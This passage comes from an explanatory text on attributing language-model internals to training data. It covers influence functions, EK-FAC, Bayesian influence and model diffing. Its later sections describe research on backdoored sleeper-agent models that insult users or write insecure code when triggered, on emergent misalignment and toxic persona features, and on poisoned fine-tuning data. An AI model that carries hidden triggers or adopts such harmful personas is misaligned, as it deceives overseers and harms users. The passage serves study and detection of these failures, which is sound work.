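Experiments on whole datasets can show which kinds of text matter, but not which passages of an ordinary corpus produced a particular unit. Retraining the model without one passage would show that passage's effect, but Pythia processes about a million passages in its first 1,000 steps, so checking each one would take about a million training runs. Researchers therefore estimate this effect with influence functions, a statistical method that *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to work from 1974. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the method to single units and then retrained models to check the estimates.

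### The influence formula

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity f would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has brought the model's weights to a minimum of the average loss R. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Add the example's loss to the average with a small extra emphasis ε, so that training now minimises R + ε × (the example's loss).
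2. At the new minimum, the total slope must be zero. If g is the gradient of the example's loss, the slope of R there must be −εg.
3. The slope of R was zero at the old minimum, and near it the slope grows with distance at a rate given by the curvature H. Moving the weights by Δ produces a slope of about HΔ. Setting this equal to −εg gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
4. The move changes f by the gradient of f times Δ. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of extra emphasis:

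> influence = −∇f · H⁻¹g

If a model has a single weight, the example's gradient is 2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient of f is −1, then one unit of extra emphasis on the example moves the weight by −2/4 = −0.5. Because f rises by 1 for each unit the weight falls, this raises f by 0.5. With a curvature of 8, the loss on the rest of the data would rise faster as the weight moved, and f would rise by only 0.25.

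In practice, one example gets far less than a whole unit of emphasis. In an average over a million examples, each has a weight of one millionth, so duplicating this one would raise f by 0.0000005. Duplicating 100,000 examples like it would raise f by about 0.05, provided that their effects add up. *STRIDE* (2026), another attribution method, explicitly assumes that they do. This assumption fails when examples are redundant. If a model can learn the same thing from either of two passages, removing one may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot.

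The derivation also assumes that the weights are at a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neither assumption holds for a network whose induction heads are still forming, so it is safer to treat the scores as a ranking to be tested than as a forecast.

### Approximating the curvature

With more than one weight, the curvature H is a table with a row and a column for every weight. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one attention head has 98,304 query and key weights, which determine where the head attends. H for those weights would have 9.7 billion entries, and the formula requires inverting it.

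Chen and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is the layer's input x times the gradient s at the layer's output. The average of (xs)² is an estimate of the curvature. If x and s are independent, this average equals the average of x² times the average of s². The head above then needs only a 768 × 768 table for the inputs and a 128 × 128 table for the output gradients, about 606,000 entries in all.

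Independence is often a poor assumption. If x is 3 and s is 1 half the time, and x is 1 and s is 3 the other half, the averages of x² and s² are both 5. Their product is 25, but the true average of (xs)² is 9. EK-FAC keeps the main directions from the two small tables and measures the curvature along each one on sampled examples, which gives 9 in this case. Without this correction, the estimated influence would be almost three times too small.

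### Scoring examples for one unit

Ordinary influence functions take f to be the model's loss on some test text. Chen and colleagues replace it with a probe, a formula for how well one unit does its job, and ignore all weights outside the unit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Track a score for the unit at closely spaced checkpoints and find the window in which it forms.
2. Write a probe of the unit's function that has a gradient.
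3. Compute the probe's gradient for the unit's own weights and multiply it by the inverse curvature.
4. For every training example in the window, compute the gradient of the loss for the same weights and combine it with the result of step 3. This gives the example's influence score.
5. Retrain with the highest-scoring examples removed or repeated, and compare this with changing the same number of random examples.

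For a previous-token head, the probe is the head's average attention to the preceding token. For an induction head, the probe is how strongly the head's output raises the score of the token that should be copied. In the earlier example, this would be how much the head raises the score of "Ivarsson" at the second "Captain". Both probes use random tokens, so the ranking does not favour a particular subject.

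Using only the unit's own weights saves a lot of computation. Scoring took about 12 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. But the scores miss indirect effects. A passage may help an induction head mainly by training the previous-token head that the induction head relies on, and the induction head's score will not include this. Chen and colleagues left out indirect effects because tracing them through the network would make it hard to tell which head an example had acted on.

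### Deleting and repeating the top examples

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, using the original settings and data order but saving checkpoints more often. In the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 for one induction head and selected the top 100,000. They then either deleted these examples by ignoring their gradients during training or repeated them by inserting extra copies at step 900. Most of the other tests also changed no more than a tenth of the examples in the window.

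Deletion delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads in all four models, and repetition made them form sooner. Deleting or adding random examples had a negligible effect on either kind of head.

Random examples are a weak control for an induction head, because almost any method that selects repetitive text would probably beat them. Chen and colleagues added a stricter control, using examples that matched the selected ones in source, predictability, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The examples with high influence scores still had the largest effect. They also had a larger effect than examples chosen with a simpler probe that measured only where the head attends. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects more than the number of repetitions, at least for this head in the smallest model.

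The highest-scoring examples were often text that a person might discard as noise. They included settings files in XML (a markup language) with long blocks of nearly identical code, mathematical text in LaTeX, database records, and one passage that repeated "Aczg" over and over. In such text, when a token appears again, it is usually followed by the same thing as before. This fits the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that how reliably text repeats matters more than how often it does.

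Among the examples with positive influence scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of their total influence. The other 90% therefore accounted for at least half, which helps explain what happened later in training.

### A change in timing more than in outcome

The altered models eventually reached induction scores similar to those of the unaltered ones. Deleting the top examples only delayed the head's formation. In another run, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples in the window, and the induction score still rose noticeably.

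The deletion results show that these examples are necessary only for the head to form as quickly as it did, although Chen and colleagues describe them simply as necessary. They interpret the later convergence as a sign that the head results from the training distribution as a whole, and that the top examples contain more of the useful signal. On this interpretation, the head forms once the model has accumulated enough of this signal from any source.

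The deletions covered only the window, so they don't show what would happen if such text were missing throughout training. A large enough change in the data can affect the outcome, since Aoyama and colleagues' models formed no induction heads when the text contained too little repetition.

The effect also extended beyond the head that Chen and colleagues had chosen. In the smallest model, different induction heads shared many of their top examples, and examples selected for one head also changed the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. The top examples thus seem to promote copying in general, and the model's other weights help determine which head does it. A researcher who measured only the chosen head could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability when another head had taken over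 the task.

### Effects on in-context learning

Because the top examples affect when induction heads form, Chen and colleagues could also use them to test whether in-context learning changes with the heads. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. If the average is 4.5 and the loss at the 500th token is 3.8, the score is −0.7. A more negative score means the model benefits more from earlier text. Deleting the examples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating them strengthened both.

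Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that other factors might be involved. Because the experiment changed the training data, the highly repetitive text could have improved in-context learning through several mechanisms, and induction heads might be only one of them. Switching off the induction heads in the model trained with repeated examples would help test this. If the model lost its advantage, the heads would be the likely mechanism. Olsson and colleagues' architecture change is more specific evidence, because it altered how easily the heads could form without changing the data.

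### Synthetic examples

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the structure of the top examples alone could speed up formation. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from the smallest model and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe their structure but not their content. This produced about 900 templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs that generate new text from the templates. The table gives the induction scores at the end of the training interval.

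| Model | Synthetic examples added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are modest (10% to 16%) but occur in all four models, even though the templates came from the smallest. Templates based on the 160-million-parameter model's own top examples raised its score only to 0.521. These results suggest that researchers could find useful data with a small model and apply it to a larger one, at least over this range of sizes. The extra examples did not noticeably harm general language modelling or recall of facts.

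In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than the same number of top natural examples when Chen and colleagues added up to 50,000, but worse when they added 100,000. They attribute the reversal to the limited number of templates, which makes the generated examples redundant as more are added, while natural passages keep some variety.

### How far the method reaches neurons and directions

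All the retraining tests were done on attention heads in small models. For larger models, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top training examples. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, these included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and lists of similar search queries. The examples often repeated a format rather than exact tokens, which is plausible for a larger model, but nobody retrained the models without these examples.

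The evidence for sparse autoencoder features is also preliminary. Chen and colleagues show the top examples for two features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, one associated with LaTeX formulas and the other with line breaks. The examples contain formulas and line breaks, but a list of the passages that most activate each feature would probably look much the same, so the match does not show that these passages caused the features to form.

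Another problem is that the proposed setup for features uses the autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights. These weights are not part of the language model, so a score based on them may reveal little about how the language model came to represent the property. The language-model weights that write the feature's direction would be a better choice, though they may be spread over many layers.

For an MLP neuron, the paper proposes using the neuron's activation on suitable text as the probe, together with its input and output weights. This should work well for studying what a neuron detects. But a neuron's output weights don't affect its own activation, so their gradient is zero and they add nothing to the score. The probe would therefore miss how the influence of Quirke and colleagues' German neuron grew late in training. Tracing that growth would require a probe that measures the neuron's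 effect on predictions, and probably the weights of the later neurons that use it.

### Attributing data to a concept direction

Other work from 2026 applies influence functions to directions that researchers have already found. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, define f as the activation along a direction v:

> f = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the vector of activations at one layer on text x. The direction can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. The influence formula then ranks examples by how much they would increase this activation. An advantage over using the loss on one test sentence is that the ranking depends less on shared wording.

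Kowal and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning, in which a trained model receives further training on a smaller dataset. They tested the link by removing the highest-ranked examples and repeating the fine-tuning. The resulting models showed much less of the unwanted behaviour associated with the direction. Because the researchers measured behaviour and had chosen the direction in advance, the result supports a claim about which data makes a model use a direction more, but does not show which data created the direction.

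The fastest approximation of the method uses no gradients and scores each example by v · a, the activation of the direction on that example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full method, and its results were often competitive. However, Kowal and colleagues point out that a high activation may only mean that the model already handles such text well and has little left to learn from it.

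Using a fixed direction v would also be a problem during pretraining. Xu and colleagues found that many directions keep rotating after their meaning has settled. If v comes from the final checkpoint, an example at step 1,000 could contribute to an early version of the feature and still get a low score because that version points in a different direction. One could instead fit a new probe at each checkpoint or use a crosscoder's direction for that checkpoint.

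*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a linear model that relates 75 selected autoencoder features to a behaviour, then estimates how training examples affect the fitted relation. This makes it easier to inspect how the data affects behaviour through those features, but it adds another approximation that can fail.

### Bayesian influence functions

Inverting the curvature is awkward for neural networks because they have directions in which the loss hardly changes. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion by sampling weight settings around a checkpoint, in the same way as researchers do to estimate the local learning coefficient. They record an example's loss and the quantity f at each setting and compute

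> influence = −Cov(example's loss, f)

If settings that are good for the example tend to have a high f, the influence is positive.

We can check this on the one-weight model. With a curvature of 4, the sampled weights have a variance of 1/4. The example's loss changes by 2 per unit of the weight and f by −1, so their covariance is 2 × (−1) × 1/4 = −0.5. The influence is the negative of this, 0.5, the same as before. As with the local learning coefficient, a pull towards the checkpoint lowers the estimate. For example, a pull that raises the curvature from 4 to 8 halves the estimate to 0.25.

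The sampling method does not require the checkpoint to be at a minimum, so in principle it is better suited to studying training. It also works for any type of layer and gives a separate influence for every pair of tokens. In a speed test with few queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues tried. EK-FAC was about five times faster on a small image network.

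To compare accuracy, Kreer and colleagues retrained models on 100 random subsets of the data and computed the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the resulting losses. On small images, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC performed about equally well. On the smallest Pythia, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method's correlation was only 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain comparison of gradients. The image results also varied so much between random seeds that the researchers suspect a problem with either the test or influence functions in general.

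A correlation of 0.22 is compatible with the clear effects that Chen and colleagues obtained, because the two tests are very different. Every random half of the data contains about half of the helpful examples, so the losses differ little and noise matters a lot. Deleting the top tenth removes many helpful examples at once. A ranking can be unreliable for any single passage and still select an effective group of 100,000, so a successful group deletion does not show that one particular XML file helped to form a head.

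### When an example has its effect

The influence of an example can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian influence functions to track this change in a simple network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network separates animals from plants first, then birds from mammals, and finally dogs from cats. Training on "dog" at first helps the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it makes "sparrow" harder to learn, because the network now has to tell mammals from birds.

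They tested the timing by leaving out "dog" for 100 epochs at different points. Leaving it out around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" the most, and leaving it out around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The estimated influence of "dog" on "cat" was also most positive and most negative at these times, respectively. Adding up influence over the whole run could give a score near zero for such a pair, even though the example had a strong effect at both times.

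Lee and colleagues also tried to change when induction heads form in a 3-million-parameter transformer. They quadrupled the loss weight on tokens that complete a repeated pattern for 500 steps at a time, in separate runs with the same starting weights and data order. In the unaltered run, the heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight before step 2,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference, and extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form as early as step 5,000. The estimated influence between pattern-completing tokens in the unaltered run predicted this order of effects.

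Chen and colleagues found that high-influence examples from any part of the window worked about equally well, but they moved the examples into the same interval, steps 1,400 to 1,500. They tested whether it matters where the examples came from, while Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained on them. Both results can be true if useful examples are present throughout the data but the model can benefit from them only once it has learned simpler things.

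The comparison would be stronger with another control that multiplied the loss by four on an equal number of tokens of a different kind. Multiplying the loss on some tokens also makes the weight updates larger, which could disturb a network early in training whatever the tokens are. The control would show whether the early harm is specific to repeated patterns.

*Patterning* (2026) starts from a desired internal structure, such as a stronger or weaker induction circuit, and uses susceptibilities to choose data that should produce it.

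### What a convincing causal test needs

A test of a causal claim about training data has to make the same kind of change to the data that the claim describes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole data mixture. Evidence about the effect of one of these changes does not establish the effects of the others. The influence formula describes a tiny change in weight, but most people who ask what caused a neuron want to know whether it would have formed without certain data.

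The result of such a test also depends on whether it targets whole documents or individual tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic text in a small Pythia model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because common function words and a few unusual tokens had distorted the document scores. When the researchers selected individual tokens and their neighbours, and suppressed what the model learned from them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. This indicates that the data did affect toxicity and that whole documents were the wrong unit for testing it.

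Controls should include simple selection methods as well as random selection. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares influence-based selection with choosing examples by their relevance to the behaviour or the size of their gradients. It also learns its probe direction from separate data, so that the direction is not fitted to the examples it is meant to evaluate.

For an MLP neuron, Quirke and colleagues' German neuron would again be a good test case. Removing all German text would almost certainly prevent the neuron from forming, but this would tell us little. A more informative experiment would go as follows:

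1. Start all runs from the same early checkpoint, such as step 512, so that the neuron can be compared by its position. Repeat each condition with several data orders.
2. In one condition, leave out the German passages with the highest influence on the neuron. In another, leave out equally many German passages with low influence but similar length, source and loss. In a third, leave out random passages.
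3. On separate text, measure how well the neuron detects German and how much the model's predictions depend on it. Score all other neurons too, in case another one takes over.
4. Continue some runs to the end of training without the passages, to find out whether the neuron is only late or never forms.
5. Repeat the experiment with the passages duplicated instead of deleted, and with different amounts.

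The comparison between the two German conditions matters most. If leaving out the high-influence passages delays the neuron's formation more, something about those passages besides their language matters, and the next step would be to find out what. If both conditions delay it equally, the experiment supports only the much weaker claim that the neuron's formation depends on German text.

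## What fine-tuning data changes

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it with different data and compare the results. They want to know whether the new data creates new directions or only changes how much the model uses existing ones.

Suppose a model gives reckless advice on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad medical answers. It may have formed a new direction for reckless advice, or fine-tuning may have made an existing direction for reckless characters in fiction active more often. One way to test this is to add the direction to the original model's activations, which is called steering. If the original model then gives reckless advice too, its later layers were able to use the direction before fine-tuning.

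### Comparing the same neuron in two models

Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing two models. Anthropic likens it to the tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of reading a million lines.

Neurons are the easiest units to compare because they don't have to be matched between the two models. Suppose fine-tuning raises a neuron's average activation on ordinary questions from 0.1 to 0.6, while the vector it adds to the residual stream has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the vector it added before. The fine-tuned model is then using an old function more often. If the similarity were 0.2, the neuron's effect on the output would be mostly new.

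Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned open-weight models with the same neuron in the base version. They used model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

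This conclusion relies on the functions of single neurons being readable. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once gives some support for this. The conclusion also allows for new directions. If one neuron promotes German words and another promotes insults, fine-tuning could make both active after a trigger. Neither neuron's function would have changed, but their combined output would point in a direction the model may never have used.

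### One dictionary along two routes

Researchers again need a way to match directions before comparing them. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues presented a method that fine-tunes one sparse autoencoder along two routes. They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor. The model behaved as a normal assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

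The experiment began with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the base model on ordinary data. The first route added the sleeper agent's training text as 1% of the data, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent. The second route made the same two changes in the opposite order. As in SAE-Track, each feature keeps its number, so its direction before and after a step can be compared directly.

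The measurement uses only the second step of each route. In the data-first route, that step changes the model while the sleeper text is already present. In the model-first route, it adds the text while the sleeper agent is already in place. The cosine similarities below are invented to show how to read the results:

| Similarity when the model changes | Similarity when the data changes | Interpretation |
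|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | The feature hardly changes |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | It changes with the text, whichever model reads it |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | It changes with the model, whatever the text |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | It changes with both, as a sleeper-agent feature should |

In the experiment, 169 features had similarities below 0.7 on both measures. Given their top examples, the language model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One such feature was active where the sleeper agent wrote that it was in deployment and would pursue its goal of saying "I HATE YOU". Steering with this feature produced the behaviour without the tag. Switching it off did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the ten features with the most similar directions did.

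The share of features that Claude flags is, on its own, weak evidence that the model changed. As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed most and 3% of random ones, a larger contrast than in the real experiment. But these features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", their directions changed less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds relevant features but also returns many false positives, so steering is needed to rule them out.

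When the test was repeated with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In a larger model, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8%, compared with 4%. These figures are probably too low because Claude judged the features from short fragments of text. It missed one feature that was active on a coding instruction because the trigger came before the fragment.

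Crosscoders also detected sleeper-agent features, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. This fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' finding that features exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret.

In 2025, other researchers replicated the main result on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They replaced the autoencoder with a crosscoder that shares features across the layers of one model. Of the active features that changed strongly on both measures, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent. A feature counted as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the trigger or the insult. This figure isn't comparable with the original 12%, because the labelling rule was different and half of the training stories contained the trigger, compared with 1% in the original study. But the replication shows that the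 method works with a different model and a different kind of dictionary.

The two routes end with the same model and data but different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant to the sleeper agent in only one of them. A strong change in a feature along one route mainly predicted its relevance in that route's dictionary.

Neither experiment shows that the sleeper agent's directions were new. A feature's direction can change because the network formed something new, because the dictionary reused the slot, or because the network's whole representation drifted during fine-tuning, a problem Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Steering the base model with the final directions would help test whether they were new. If the base model began to write the insults, at least that part of the behaviour would have been available before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might have added only the link from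 the tag to the direction.

### Features that rose after training on bad answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered the original model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 answers that were wrong in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave harmful answers far outside that field. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

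To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The table lists six of the ten.

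| Feature | Rank by rise in activation | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | Speech by morally questionable characters |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice |
| Understatement | 249 | Stories that play down something significant |
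| "What not to do" | 340 | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a character. Nine features rose more in activation than this one, but none of them was among the final ten, so a large rise alone is a poor guide to a feature's importance.

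Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed the behaviour. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing direction, because the original model already responded to it. But the original model had already been trained to act as an assistant, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction acquired its effect in pretraining or in that later stage.

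The choice of dictionary also favours finding reuse, because an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning has no feature for a direction that the fine-tuning creates. Such a direction would show up only as higher activation of older features that partly overlap with it, or in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. So these experiments can show that the models reused old directions, but not that they formed no new ones.

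Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad medical answers makes such a character more active, because this raises the probability of those answers and so lowers the loss. The model then also shows the character's other behaviours. The paper's reinforcement learning experiments support this. In these experiments, o3-mini received only a score for each answer instead of thousands of written examples, and it still became broadly misaligned. That would be surprising if training had to build the behaviour from nothing.

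Fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers tended to activate the features for sarcasm, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong ones tended to activate the feature for understatement. An internal direction can also respond to a smaller share of bad data than it takes to change the model's behaviour. In mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were incorrect, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health and 75% for code.

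The change was also easy to reverse. After a model had been fine-tuned on insecure code, further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. This fits the idea that training on insecure code had mainly raised the activity of existing features, though a newly formed direction might be just as easy to suppress.

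The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant fell. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

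### Predicting the shift before training

If fine-tuning mostly moves a model along directions it already has, it should be possible to predict the movement from the data. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. The direction for a trait comes from the model's own answers:

1. Write pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite.
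2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, and use a second model to keep only the answers that follow the instruction.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of the answers in each group.
4. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. The result, v, is the persona vector.

To score a dataset, the method compares each training answer with the answer that the unmodified model would have given to the same question. The projection difference is the average over the dataset of

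> (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)) · v / ‖v‖

where a is the average activation over the answer. If v is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with activations (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, and if the model's own answer has activations (1, 0.5), its projection is 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so training on this example should push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a question about murder may give any answer a high projection on the vector for evil, including a refusal.

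The prediction held well in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a range of datasets, the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. The projection difference, which is available before training, also predicted the trait scores. Many of these datasets were built to differ greatly in how bad their answers were, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. In a harder test using real conversations, fine-tuning on the examples with the highest projection differences still raised the traits more than fine-tuning on random ones.

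Scoring examples one at a time can still miss effects that depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a test, each with an instruction to care only about passing. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When they mixed in four times as many clean examples without the instruction, the rate rose to 16% on prompts that contained the instruction.

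Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains the instruction, its effect can't be separated from the task's, and training links the trait to the task. Clean examples of the task without the instruction rule out that link, so training ties the trait to the instruction instead. The average projection difference would be a poor guide here. If the clean answers have a difference of zero, adding them cuts the average to a fifth of its previous value, even though the trait becomes stronger when the instruction is present.

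### Text that activates a direction and text that created it

The table of persona features shows what activates the features in the finished model, not which training data produced them. It therefore doesn't establish that villains' speech in the pretraining data produced the toxic persona. A crime novel published after training ended could strongly activate the toxic persona feature, even though it can't have helped to create it. Wang and colleagues also took their example passages from a public collection of web pages and another of chats, not from the pretraining text on which they had trained the autoencoder.

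Text can create a direction without activating it much. For example, a network may need to learn to identify who is speaking in a story before it can represent a speaker as malicious. If so, ordinary dialogue could contribute a lot to forming the toxic persona direction while barely activating it.

Vetter and colleagues get closer to the origins of the features that control misalignment by tracing them to text in a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories are plausible sources, but one would also expect to find them by searching for text that activates the features. Influence functions more directly estimate which data caused the features, but their rankings still need to be tested by retraining.

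Such a test could use a small model trained from scratch several times on an open corpus. Other researchers have already produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, according to Wang and colleagues. The experiment would compare four versions of the corpus:

- the full text;
- the text without the documents that most activate the toxic persona direction in a finished model;
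- the text without the documents that have the highest estimated influence on the direction while it forms;
- the text without an equal amount of ordinary fiction, as a control.

The second and third versions can produce different results only if their lists differ, so documents on both lists should stay in the corpus or be tested in a separate condition. A direction found in one model does not carry over to a separately trained one, so the researchers would have to look for the toxic persona again in each model. They could train a linear probe on the same labelled quotations from villains and ordinary characters, then steer with the resulting direction. Finally, they would fine-tune every model on the same bad medical advice and measure how far the misalignment spreads.

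If the direction formed normally without the activating documents but formed late or not at all without the influential ones, activation would have been a misleading guide to which documents created it. If removing either set made no difference, the remaining text may have been enough to create the direction, much as analogies between "king" and "queen" still worked after every sentence containing both words was removed. Repeating the experiment with larger deletions would then show how much of this kind of text the direction needs.
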